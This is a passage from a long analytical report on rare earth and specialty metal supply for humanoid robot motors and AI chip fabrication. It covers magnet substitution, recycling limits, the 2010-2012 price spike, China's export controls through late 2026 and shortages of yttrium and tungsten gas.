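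Most electric cars use motors with rare-earth magnets, so there is room for such a shift, though sources disagree about how much. According to Alden, 66% of fully electric cars and 95% of plug-in hybrids have NdFeB motors, which works out to about 76% of all electric cars. Astemo cites over 80% of motors in 2024, and Adamas Intelligence's *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction* (2025) puts the share of cars at 97%. Part of the difference may come from cars with two motors, only one of which contains magnets.

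Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* points out that using more magnet-free motors would increase demand for copper. This is probably a good trade, because the copper market is much larger than the rare earth market.

### Recycling

Recyclers can treat magnet scrap from factories and from discarded products. Factory waste from grinding and cutting is easy to collect. Sprecher and colleagues estimate that grinding losses come to 10 to 20% of production, and say that factories can dissolve this waste in acid and separate the metals. Magnets in discarded products are much harder to recycle. Each product usually contains too little magnet material to pay for taking it apart. The magnets also oxidise easily and come in many grades, so a mixed batch makes poor new magnets.

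Companies announced at least seven recycling factories between 2011 and 2013, but the amount of recycled magnet material on the market stayed negligible. Sprecher and colleagues estimated from interviews that it takes five to eight years to start recycling 40 tonnes a year from computer hard disks and another two to ten years to increase that tenfold.

Robots should be easier to recycle than hard disks, because each contains kilograms of magnet and a large owner may retire hundreds of the same model at once. While the industry is growing fast, though, there are too few old robots. If robots last seven years, this year's scrap comes from the robots built seven years ago. With production growing at a rate g each year, perfect recycling could supply at most this fraction of the magnets in new robots:

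1 / (1 + g)^7

Goldman's forecasts for 2030 and 2035 imply growth of about 49% a year, at which recycling could supply at most 6% of the metal needed. That maximum rises to 51% at 10% growth and 100% with no growth. Recycling therefore can't contribute much during a robot boom, but it could supply much of the metal needed to maintain the fleet afterwards.

### The price spike of 2010 to 2012

Users of rare earth magnets have had to save metal in a hurry once before. China mined about 98% of the world's rare earths in the years before 2010, and had been lowering its export quotas and raising its export duties since the middle of the decade. Adamas Intelligence traces the price of dysprosium oxide in China:

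| Date | Price per kilogram | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | $91 | Quotas are 13% lower than in 2005, and duties have reached 25% on some products |
| August 2009 | $114 | A draft Chinese report hints at banning exports of five rare earths |
| January 2010 | $129 | China cuts its first quota of the year and doubles the duty on an iron-dysprosium alloy |
| January 2011 | $343 | Follows a 72% cut to the second quota of 2010, a temporary ban on exports to Japan, and news of a further 35% cut |
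| May 2011 | $799 | The price has risen by 17 to 31% in each of the last four months |
| June 2011 | $1,440 | China cracks down on illegal mining |
| August 2011 | $2,377 | The price peaks at 26 times its level of January 2009 |
| February 2012 | $1,633 | |
| December 2012 | $748 | |
| 2016 | About $180 | |

Neodymium rose too, from between $25 and $45 a kilogram in the years before 2010 to $450 by mid-2011, according to Powertrain & Energy (2012). Dysprosium had already more than doubled in price by July 2010, two months before China banned exports to Japan during a territorial dispute, which people often blame for the spike. Dysprosium rose only modestly for the rest of that year, and the steepest increases came in 2011.

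Buyers made the shortage worse by stockpiling out of fear. Sprecher and colleagues tracked 220 events at 40 companies and other organisations, interviewed 16 experts, and found that stocks were large when the crisis began. Buyers didn't think these stocks would last until they could redesign their products, so they bought more at almost any price. Japanese carmakers began building a dysprosium stockpile at the height of the crisis. Santoku, a large Japanese rare earth trader, already held a year's supply, but its customers demanded that it hold two. It bought the second year's supply at the highest prices and could not recover the cost when prices fell.

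At first, magnet makers passed the higher costs on to customers. One of Smith's experts estimated that the price of some magnet grades rose by more than 600% between January 2010 and August 2011. Dysprosium sometimes accounted for as much as 95% of a magnet's cost. The experts rated switching to an existing production process, especially grain-boundary diffusion, as the most important response of the next few years, and changing to another type of magnet as the least important. However, they were judging magnets for wind turbines, and makers of smaller products changed magnets more readily.

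A major magnet supplier told Sprecher and colleagues that about 20% of its customers moved to lower grades of NdFeB and about 10% to samarium-cobalt magnets. Samarium-cobalt tolerates heat well, but samarium is itself a rare earth and has been under Chinese export control since April 2025, so the same switch would protect less against supply problems today. Overall, Sprecher and colleagues estimate that substitution reduced demand for NdFeB magnets by about 10% of the market each year, and that the reduction could eventually reach 20 to 50%. They consider their figures accurate only to an order of magnitude.

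The dysprosium content of heat-resistant magnets fell by up to half within three years. If a 26-fold price rise caused the whole drop, the demand elasticity was about −0.2. Shojaeddini and colleagues estimate −0.11 in the short run and −0.76 in the long run, which would mean cuts of 30% and 92% for the same price rise. The actual cut was between the two, as expected when the price stayed very high for only about a year.

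New supply helped less. Output outside China grew from 3,500 tonnes before the crisis to 16,000 tonnes in 2014, while official Chinese output fell from 130,000 to 95,000 tonnes. The increase offset just over a third of the fall, though some buyers also obtained illegally mined material that official figures leave out. Sprecher and colleagues attribute how quickly the new output began mainly to existing mines that started recovering rare earths alongside other metals. Projects that had to open a new mine took 4 to 13 years from announcement to production.

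Dysprosium lost more than two-thirds of its value between August 2011 and December 2012, before the largest yearly increase in output outside China, which came between 2012 and 2013. This timing suggests that weaker demand drove prices down. Panic buying had stopped, and companies that had bought too much could use their stocks. Users were also buying less, at first by accepting lower grades and later by redesigning their products. New mines probably affected prices at this stage mostly by making buyers less worried about future supply. Sprecher and colleagues estimate that the supply chain as a whole took about two years to make up for the loss.

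### What lasted after prices fell

In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz drew an optimistic lesson from how quickly China lost its power over rare earth customers. China had seemed ideally placed to put pressure on them, but buyers used less, other countries' mines were already on the way, and traders found gaps in the quotas. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this account, finding that policies meant to help one country's rare earth industry can speed up innovation abroad.

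Some of the savings outlasted the high prices. Smith found that magnet makers kept using the new processes after dysprosium became cheaper again, although another large fall in price might bring the old ones back. By contrast, Adamas calculates that motors without rare earths grew from under 1% of electric car sales in 2010 to over 12% in late 2017, six years after the price peak, and then fell back to about 3%. It calls the rise a textbook case of buyers abandoning a material after a price shock. The shock probably doesn't explain all of the rise, because Tesla had used magnet-free motors since before the spike. Tesla changed to motors with magnets with the Model 3 in 2017.

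Dependence on China continued, and for magnets it grew. Sprecher and colleagues measured the concentration of production with an index that reaches 10,000 when one country makes everything. For mining, the index fell from about 9,400 to 7,400 after the crisis, but for magnets it kept rising as Chinese factories expanded. Low prices had put most new mines on hold, and Molycorp, the American company that had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015. Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* reports that several Western car producers had to shut down temporarily when China introduced new controls in April 2025.

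Gholz was right that a price spike fades as buyers adapt. But the fall in prices also removed the reason to pay for mines, refineries and magnet factories outside China, so buyers were almost as exposed to the next cutoff as they had been to the first. They also have less room to adapt now. In 2011 magnet makers could halve their dysprosium use with a process that had been available since 2002. Most of them already use it, and none of the newer options is as close to a drop-in replacement.

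### Ten million robots with fewer rare earths

The table adds up the savings for ten million humanoids a year, each with 3.25 kilograms of magnets in an even mix of H and SH grades. The first row shows their needs without grain-boundary diffusion. The third row assumes that ferrite replaces half of the NdFeB by weight, and the last row assumes that high gear ratios also reduce the starting amount of magnets to 2 kilograms per robot.

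| Design | NdPr | Share of 2024 sales | Heavy rare earths (as dysprosium) | Share of 2024 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No savings | 8,600 t | 10% | 1,140 t | 24% |
| Dysprosium halved | 9,200 t | 11% | 570 t | 12% |
| Dysprosium halved, half ferrite | 4,600 t | 5% | 280 t | 6% |
| The same with high gear ratios | 2,800 t | 3% | 180 t | 4% |

Halving the dysprosium and using ferrite for half the magnets together cut the need for heavy rare earths by 75% and for NdPr by 47%. The usual estimates for robots already assume the halved dysprosium, so ferrite would cut those estimates by 50% for both heavy rare earths and NdPr. That would bring NdPr demand well below the 7,800 tonnes a year that refineries outside China produce.

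The amount of rare earths saved depends on which joints switch to ferrite. Hips and knees have the largest motors, so they presumably contain much of the magnet material. A maker that used ferrite only in the smaller half of the joints would save much less than half of the rare earths. Ferrite motors would also make the robot heavier, so the remaining joints would need slightly stronger magnets, with perhaps 4% more material if the magnets grow in proportion to the robot's weight.

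Replacing half the rare-earth magnets in robots with ferrite would raise the number of robots that could be built each year with all the NdPr sold in 2024 from about 95 million to 190 million. If robot output grows by 49% a year, the switch would delay reaching that limit by only 21 months, the time it takes output to double.

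## China's control of rare earth refining and exports

Even if the world produces enough NdPr for robots, most of it passes through Chinese refineries. Since April 2025, China's commerce ministry has also decided case by case which foreign buyers may receive heavy rare earths and magnets containing them.

### How concentrated the supply is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They write each producer's share of output as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

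HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Squaring each country's share gives large producers extra weight. Four countries with a quarter of output each give an index of 2,500, and a single country that produces everything gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers that would result in the same index. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

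Akimitsu calculates the index by country at each stage of production. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, which adds about 8,100 points (0.9² × 10,000) to the index for processing. The other countries' 10% could add at most 100 points.

| Material | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
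| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

Rare earth reserves are as concentrated as if three countries held equal shares. The equivalent number is two for mining and 1.2 for processing. Magnet making is even more concentrated, with China making 94% of sintered NdFeB magnets (made by pressing and fusing powder), according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. That share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, of at least 8,836 out of a maximum of 10,000.

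### Did China build its position or inherit it?

Akimitsu concludes that the concentration was "built, not found", because the ore is much more widely spread than the refineries. The US Geological Survey has since halved its estimate of Brazil's reserves, which raises China's share of reserves from 52% to about 59% and the concentration index to roughly 3,800. The index for reserves is still far below those for mining and processing, so the conclusion holds.

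The United States led the world in rare earth production until the 1980s, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a policy briefing, attributes China's rise to subsidies, lax enforcement of environmental rules and scale, which together made production elsewhere unprofitable. The briefing cites an estimate that China invested about $57 billion in critical minerals between 2000 and 2021.

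The claim is less secure for dysprosium and terbium, because reserve totals give little information about where the heavy rare earths are. In CSIS's *Analyzing the Escalating U.S.-China Trade Conflict and Rare Earth Export Restrictions*, the minerals specialist Gracelin Baskaran puts China's share of heavy rare earth processing near 100%. Ores rich in heavy rare earths also exist outside China. CSIS reports large deposits of ion-adsorption clay in Malaysia, and a Saudi ministry estimates that one site holds 552,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. But the ministry hopes to attract investors, so its estimate may be optimistic, and nobody has yet shown that mining the Saudi deposit would be profitable.

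Other countries could build up rare earth refining as China did, but matching its position may take them a long time. Akimitsu points out that Chinese refiners have two decades of practice, while a new plant has to secure both ore and customers before anyone will finance it. The established producers can also cut prices until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Akimitsu therefore counts rare earth processing among the supplies that no country can rebuild quickly, and recommends stockpiles in the meantime.

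### The controls, date by date

China regulates these exports as "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. On 4 April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licences for seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers magnets made with them.

In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. The two lists leave out only lanthanum, cerium, neodymium, praseodymium and promethium, so NdPr on its own needs no licence. A magnet containing dysprosium does need one, and the grades that robot makers probably use all contain some.

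The October rules covered foreign-made products with even trace Chinese content, as well as raw materials (Baskaran, 2025, *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*). They also restricted processing technology and stopped skilled Chinese workers from joining foreign projects, which would have made it harder to build refineries elsewhere.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and China suspended the October rules. The White House said China had also agreed to "effectively eliminate" its existing controls. But according to Reuters' *China's Tight Control Over Rare Earths Remains Painful Legacy of Invalidated Tariffs*, China left the April licences in place. China says it approves eligible requests.

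| Introduced | Measure | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths; rules on technology and foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
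| January 2026 | Restrictions on sales to Japan | Still affecting trade in the latest figures, for August |
| June 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to ten US companies | No suspension announced |

On 9 November 2026, one day before the first suspension was due to end, China extended it for only two months (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) includes the ministry's statement). The second suspension, which covers restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, was also close to expiring when China extended it by two months later that month, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. The April 2025 licensing system was still in effect on 1 December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

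Talks have not produced anything longer-lasting. On 6 November, American officials told China's vice premier that his government had to start honouring its promises on rare earths, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). A summit in Shenzhen on 19 November ended with no new agreement on rare earths (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026)). The Busan deal expires on 10 January, but Trump and Xi may meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

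The restrictions on Japan have a different cause. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) links them to remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. They began in January, according to Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026). They also extend beyond rare earths; China exported no tungsten carbide to Japan for six months up to July.

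The June ban was retaliation for a Pentagon list that labelled dozens of Chinese firms as military companies. Its targets include MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet factory in Oklahoma. Both are supposed to help end American dependence on China. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* predicts that the ban will have almost no effect on China's magnet exports but will cut the two companies off from Chinese processing chemicals and technical help.

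### What happened to trade

China's magnet exports to the United States fell to 46.4 tonnes in May 2025, the month after licensing began. They had recovered to 512 tonnes by August 2026, though this was 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX. Shipments to Europe recovered faster at first. In November 2025, just after the truce, they were 60% higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11% lower, according to CSIS.

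| Trade flow | Period | Amount | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets, China to United States | August 2026 | 512 t | −13% in a year |
| Magnets, China to Germany | August 2026 | – | −22% in a year |
| Magnets, China to Japan | July 2026 | 111 t | −52% in a year |
| Magnets, China to Japan | August 2026 | 212 t | −17% in a year |
| Magnets, China to all countries | July 2026 | – | −4% in a year |
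| Rare earths and related products, China to United States | June 2026 | 1,700 t | −49% in a year |
| Rare earths and related products, China to Japan | June 2026 | 1,600 t | −44% in a year |
| Rare earths and related products, China to Netherlands | June 2026 | 1,400 t | +121% in a year |
| Dysprosium, imports to Japan | January–June 2026 | 13 t | −82% from the same months of 2024 |

The Japanese magnet figures come from News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* and China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026), and the June figures come from China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). Most of the comparisons are with months in 2025 when licensing had already begun, so they may understate the total decline. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall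 despite trade truce* (2026) compares with 2022 to 2024, before licensing began, and finds shipments to the US 20% lower.

Hsiao reports that China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, while sales to the United States stayed low. Some buyers lost supply because of where they were, not because of a general shortage.

American imports of rare earths have fallen much further than imports of magnets. Rare earth imports remain nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions, according to a CSIS analysis summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). The drop will affect the new American magnet factories, which need the metals themselves, but companies that buy finished magnets may hardly notice it. Before the controls, the United States imported only traces of dysprosium and terbium as raw materials, so the factories have few established suppliers.

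China's export controls have affected dysprosium most. Japan imported none in four of the first six months of 2026, and the price in Europe has risen sevenfold from its level before the controls, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026). The magnet maker Proterial obtained licences for some shipments until November 2025 but had received no more by July 2026. Many Japanese companies are using up their stocks to keep customers supplied.

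For a robot maker, the price of dysprosium matters much less than the licence to export it. The dysprosium in a mid-range humanoid costs about $16 at the average 2025 price, so a sevenfold rise would add roughly $95 to a machine that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Proterial's difficulty is that it cannot make up for a missing licence by paying more.

In April 2025 Elon Musk told investors that the magnet controls were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military use. Argus reports that each robot needs 3.5 to 4 kilograms of magnets, so a thousand robots need at most 4 tonnes, less than 1% of China's magnet shipments to the United States in August 2026. Musk's remarks show that licensing delayed the project, but not by how long, and a robot still in development can fall behind for many other reasons.

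Suspended controls can affect the market too. Erbium, which is used in fibre-optic equipment for data centres, is on the October 2025 list. TrendForce reports that erbium's European price rose 50% between early June and early August 2026 as traders and users stockpiled in case the truce ended. A suspension also does not guarantee deliveries. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* found growing evidence that gallium exports to the United States had not meaningfully resumed.

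### Money promised and tonnes produced

The United States has responded with more than $7.3 billion in commitments from five departments and agencies, by CSIS's count. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, a deal that made the department the company's largest shareholder. It also lent the company $150 million, partly to add heavy rare earth separation at Mountain Pass.

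The most unusual part of the deal is a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the company's NdPr. When the market price is lower, the government pays the difference. NdPr oxide averaged $69 in 2025, so the guarantee would be worth $41 a kilogram at that price, or $41 million for every 1,000 tonnes. It protects MP Materials against the price-cutting that Akimitsu describes. If robot makers paid the guaranteed price themselves, each mid-range robot would cost about $45 more. Replacing Chinese NdPr would therefore add little to the cost of each robot, if the refineries were built.

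Australia has lent the mining company Iluka $1.25 billion for a refinery. Japan began investing in foreign rare earth projects in 2011, and a state agency put $250 million into the Australian company Lynas. In May 2025 Lynas's Malaysian plant became the first outside China to produce dysprosium oxide commercially, according to CSIS. The US government has since also promised to buy Lynas's oxides for at least $110 a kilogram.

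Much of the announced money is far from producing metal. The US Export-Import Bank has issued nearly $4 billion in letters of intent for rare earth projects, which don't commit the bank to lend. The United States has also signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals with other governments, most of them not legally binding, as Baskaran told S&P Global. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* forecasts that most American and allied projects will reach full scale only around 2035.

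Mountain Pass produced 8,900 tonnes of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, the most in decades, but only part of that was NdPr. The total output met a third of American consumption. The United States imported the other 18,100 tonnes, 71% of it from China. CSIS says production has changed only modestly in a year, though it expected new magnet factories to start up in the summer of 2026.

Robot makers may also have to wait until the armed forces have been supplied. From 1 January 2027, American weapons makers can no longer use Chinese rare earths or magnets. The Defense Department has agreed to take all the output of MP Materials' second magnet factory for ten years. CSIS expects the government-backed projects to meet much of the military's needs by 2030, but is unsure whether they can also supply other industries, particularly with heavy rare earths.

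### How many robots could do without China?

Alden estimates that refineries outside China produce 7,800 tonnes of NdPr a year. That would be enough for 8.5 million mid-range humanoids, or between 6 and 14 million depending on how much magnet each contains. Alden's figure for production is close to 9% of world sales in 2024, so it probably comes from China's 91% share of refining and not from a count of individual plants.

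Robot makers won't get all the non-Chinese NdPr, because carmakers, wind turbine manufacturers and the military need it too. A tenth of it would be enough for 850,000 robots, close to the 890,000 that Goldman Sachs forecasts worldwide in 2030. Since China now makes nearly all humanoids, factories elsewhere will probably still be building far fewer than that in 2030. Non-Chinese NdPr should therefore meet their needs until at least then.

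Magnet factories may limit robot production more than refineries do. After factory waste, the NdPr sold in 2024 could make roughly 240,000 tonnes of magnets. The 6% made outside China would then be about 14,000 tonnes, enough for 4.4 million robots if no other industry bought any. CSIS puts Japan's share of the magnet market at 15%, which conflicts with China's 94% share unless the two figures measure different things. Japan's factories might therefore support more than 4.4 million robots, but only if they can get dysprosium.

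Dysprosium is the scarcest of the three inputs outside China, but a robot needs so little that even small plants would help. Ten tonnes is enough for about 175,000 mid-range humanoids. If other countries refined an amount equal to 1% of the heavy rare earths sold in 2024, they could supply more than 800,000 robots. Until they do, a robot maker without a licence would have to either use dysprosium-free magnets and keep its motors cooler, or accept heavier ferrite motors.

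### Lasting leverage, or a spur to rivals

China's exports to the United States and Japan fell during political disputes with each country, while its total magnet exports hit a record. These figures fit poorly with China's presentation of the controls as ordinary regulation. China Daily, a state newspaper, describes them as protecting national security and meeting international obligations, and quotes a professor who calls the system increasingly "rules-based".

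Critics who see the controls as lasting leverage point to what China has gained. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* notes that the White House announced renewed access to minerals as one result of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, so Washington had to negotiate for something it used to buy freely. CSIS argues that fear of losing rare earths has repeatedly held the United States back from using its own tariffs, sanctions and technology controls. China risks little by applying this pressure, since the United States takes only about 10% of its magnet exports, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Beijing also learns from licence applications which foreign companies depend on which materials.

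CSIS says the controls have "backfired" by pushing other countries to build supply chains that bypass China. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, thinks buyers everywhere now have a stronger reason to find other sources or do without. But in November 2026, American officials were still asking for deliveries, and Japan had gone months without dysprosium. *The Rare Earth Pause* (Herndon, 2025) had been too optimistic in predicting that China's threat would not hit "anywhere near as hard" by then. Still, the damage so far has been limited. TrendForce reports no major production losses among Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment, which also depend on rare earths, although their stocks are shrinking.

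The aftermath of the 2010 to 2012 price spike suggests that this kind of incentive works slowly and can fade. Japan's investments took 14 years to produce dysprosium outside China. Mining spread to more countries, but Akimitsu's index of mining concentration climbed back from 3,768 in 2020 to 5,054 by 2025, and processing stayed overwhelmingly Chinese. Guaranteed prices are the main reason to expect a better result this time, because MP Materials and Lynas will receive them even if China floods the market, but most other projects have no such protection.

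China's leverage is therefore likely to last into the early 2030s and could weaken after that. Until then, robot makers outside China will need little rare earth metal, but they may need a Chinese licence for nearly every magnet. Goldman's forecast of 6.5 million robots a year is for 2035, about when most rival projects should reach full scale. If low prices end those projects before then, as they did most new mines after 2012, companies trying to build millions of robots outside China would compete with carmakers and the military for roughly the same 7,800 tonnes of NdPr.

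## Metals used in small amounts to make chips

China's export licences affect chip factories as well as robot joints. An AI accelerator, a processor that trains and runs AI models, is a silicon chip packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Making either the chip or the memory requires yttrium, tungsten and high-purity quartz, and the newest processors also need a trace of germanium. Gallium and scandium go mainly into radio, laser and power chips, so a shortage of them would hurt phone makers before AI companies.

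### What each material does

Yttrium oxide coatings protect etching chambers from plasma, but little of the oxide is needed. A coating with an assumed thickness of 0.2 millimetres takes about a kilogram of oxide per square metre, not counting powder that misses the surface. Ten tonnes would cover 10,000 square metres, and the world produces at least 10,000 tonnes a year, nearly all of it in China. Aluminium oxide can also be used, but fluorine plasma wears it away faster. Coated parts wear out gradually, so a fab that could not get new ones might run the old ones for longer and accept more defective chips.

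Tungsten hexafluoride, the gas that supplies the tungsten for a chip's vertical connections, reacts with hydrogen and leaves solid metal behind:

WF₆ + 3 H₂ → W + 6 HF

The supplier EMD Group's product page, *WF6 ─ Tungsten Hexafluoride Megaclass*, offers tungsten hexafluoride gas of 99.9995% purity for processors and memory. Flash memory, which stores data in AI servers, needs the most of this gas because its cells sit in tall stacks. A 200-layer design needs about 200 rounds of tungsten deposition, according to TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026).

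World demand for tungsten hexafluoride is 8,000 to 11,000 tonnes a year, according to 虎嗅网's *中国钨粉出口管制引发日本六氟化钨产业震荡* (2026), a Chinese commentary that openly takes China's side. It estimates that Samsung and TSMC each need up to 1,000 tonnes in 2026, SK Hynix 700 and Micron 500. Tungsten makes up 62% of the gas by weight, so a year's supply contains 4,900 to 6,800 tonnes of the metal, or 6 to 8% of what the world mined in 2025. If somebody could purify that much tungsten, chipmakers could outbid drill-bit makers for it.

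Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some parts of flash memory. Samsung has used it since 2024, and SK Hynix reportedly plans to use it in a 375-layer design. 虎嗅网 expects this use to reach about 30 tonnes in 2027. Because molybdenum is less dense, 30 tonnes of it fills as much space as 57 tonnes of tungsten, which would take about 90 tonnes of tungsten hexafluoride gas to deposit. The saving is only about 1% of demand for the gas. 虎嗅网 gives less than 0.4% because it compares the weight of the molybdenum with the weight of the gas.

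Molten silicon slowly dissolves the wall of its quartz crucible, so wafer makers must keep replacing their crucibles. The best quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which leaves China among the buyers at risk of losing supply. Crucible makers can line the inside with synthetic silica instead, at a higher cost. Flooding from Hurricane Helene stopped both of Spruce Pine's producers in September 2024, but they were working again within weeks, so the industry could draw on its stocks without having to test substitutes.

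Fabs receive germanium as germane, a specialty gas included in SEMI's *Electronic Specialty Gases Report*. To make the newest transistors, they stack thin layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the silicon-germanium to leave separate sheets of silicon. Three silicon-germanium layers, each 10 nanometres thick and 30% germanium, would contain about 4 milligrams of germanium across a whole wafer. A million wafers would need 4 kilograms, or 400 kilograms if 99% of the gas were wasted. Much more germanium goes into optical fibre, where it helps keep light inside the glass.

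Accelerators contain almost no gallium, but data centres use gallium arsenide lasers to send data between servers and gallium nitride switches to convert power efficiently. Operators could instead use copper cables for some short links, and silicon or silicon carbide in power supplies. Phone makers have fewer alternatives to the gallium arsenide amplifiers that transmit radio signals.

Scandium improves the filters that let a phone pick out one radio frequency among many. The world produces only several tens of tonnes a year. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that parts made with scandium go into "essentially every 5G smartphone and base station", according to the Taipei Times. Chipmakers also use some scandium in advanced processing and packaging, so a shortage might affect accelerators somewhat.

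### Why a fab cannot quickly switch

Chipmakers test a new material or supplier before using it in production, a process called qualification. Engineers first analyse a sample in the laboratory, then try it in one machine, then make a small batch of chips before moving to full production. A wafer usually takes two to four months to pass through an advanced fab, and a fault may not show up until the finished chip fails, so a few rounds of tests and corrections can easily take more than a year.

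Qualifying tungsten hexafluoride takes at least 18 months, according to 虎嗅网, which says that a slight drop in purity can ruin millions of dollars' worth of wafers. Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026), in *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, give 18 to 24 months. TrendForce cites analysts who give the same range, but their estimate includes building new capacity as well as winning customers' approval, so qualification alone may sometimes take less time.

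In the first year of a shortage, a fab can hardly use any material it has not already approved. Its elasticity of substitution is close to zero, which is when missing inputs do the most damage. But it can buy more from another approved supplier as soon as that supplier has material to sell. Peric, China's largest producer of tungsten hexafluoride, already sells to TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix. In a sudden shortage, the number of approved suppliers and whether they all depend on the same country therefore matter more than the number of companies that could in principle make the material.

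### The yttrium shortage

Chinese yttrium exports to the United States fell from 333 tonnes in the eight months before China began requiring export licences in April 2025 to 17 tonnes in the eight months after. In February 2026 they were 20 tonnes, less than a third of the 66 tonnes shipped in January 2025, according to CSIS. By then the price had risen about 69-fold in a year. Besides the two North American coating companies that had paused production, another firm in the same supply chain ran out and stopped selling products containing yttrium oxide, the Taipei Times reports.

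The US Geological Survey estimates yttrium's short-run demand elasticity at 0.06, which implies that a 69-fold price rise would cut use by only about 22%. Imports from China fell by 95%, so if the estimate is roughly right, American users covered most of the difference from stocks and other countries. But the estimate is based on much smaller price changes and could be well off for a rise this large.

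Japan, a major producer of chipmaking equipment, lost most of its yttrium imports later. It imported 204 tonnes in the first half of 2026, 74% less than in the first half of 2024, even though it bought from 12 countries and regions outside China. TrendForce reports that Mitsui Kinzoku, which had planned to make materials for chipmaking equipment from Chinese yttrium, had little capacity left for exports. AGC, which coats equipment parts, had not interrupted production but was looking for materials from outside China.

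These falls total roughly 1,600 tonnes a year, or 11 to 16% of world output, so most of the world's yttrium was still being sold somewhere or used within China. Some may have reached equipment makers by other routes. China's rare earth exports to the Netherlands more than doubled while those to Japan fell, and TrendForce reports speculation that China was protecting its trade with the Dutch in chipmaking equipment.

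Chip output does not appear to have suffered. The shortage had not reduced American production by February 2026, and Japan's equipment makers had avoided major disruption as of August. Penny Langford, writing for the mining magazine Skillings, credits stocks, other suppliers and engineering adjustments. Yttrium's position in the supply chain also helps, because the coating company's powder, the equipment maker's finished parts and the fab's spares must all run out before a shortage stops any wafer production. Because of this delay, a year without lost chips is only moderate evidence that fabs could manage without Chinese yttrium for much longer.

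Scandium supplies are less secure. American chipmakers waited months for new Chinese licences and asked Washington for help. The United States produces no scandium, and Patel thought stocks would last months rather than years.

### Did Japan stop making tungsten gas?

China exported no high-purity tungsten powder to Japan from February to April 2026. The powder accounts for 60 to 70% of the cost of making tungsten hexafluoride gas. Japan's two producers of the gas, Kanto Denka Kogyo and Central Glass, had bought nearly all their powder from China. Together they make 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes of the gas a year, about a quarter of the world's supply.

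In April the Korean trade publication The Elec reported that both companies had warned Korean chipmakers of possible interruptions. TrendForce's *Potential Supply Disruptions of Tungsten Hexafluoride from Japan* (2026) cited reports that stocks would last only until mid-year. By June, TrendForce was reporting an expected "permanent" halt from July, and the South China Morning Post described a plan to suspend production. Sinolytics' *Targeted cut* stated as fact that both companies were "ceasing production from July 1".

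Kanto Denka denied the rumour on 8 June, telling investors that it could still buy tungsten and that, with recycled metal and supplies from other countries, it would not have to stop production, according to 虎嗅网. The commentary traces the rumour to the Korean report, which mentioned only cuts in output. English-language trade outlets reported the cuts as a permanent stop, and Chinese bloggers then added a date for the last shipment.

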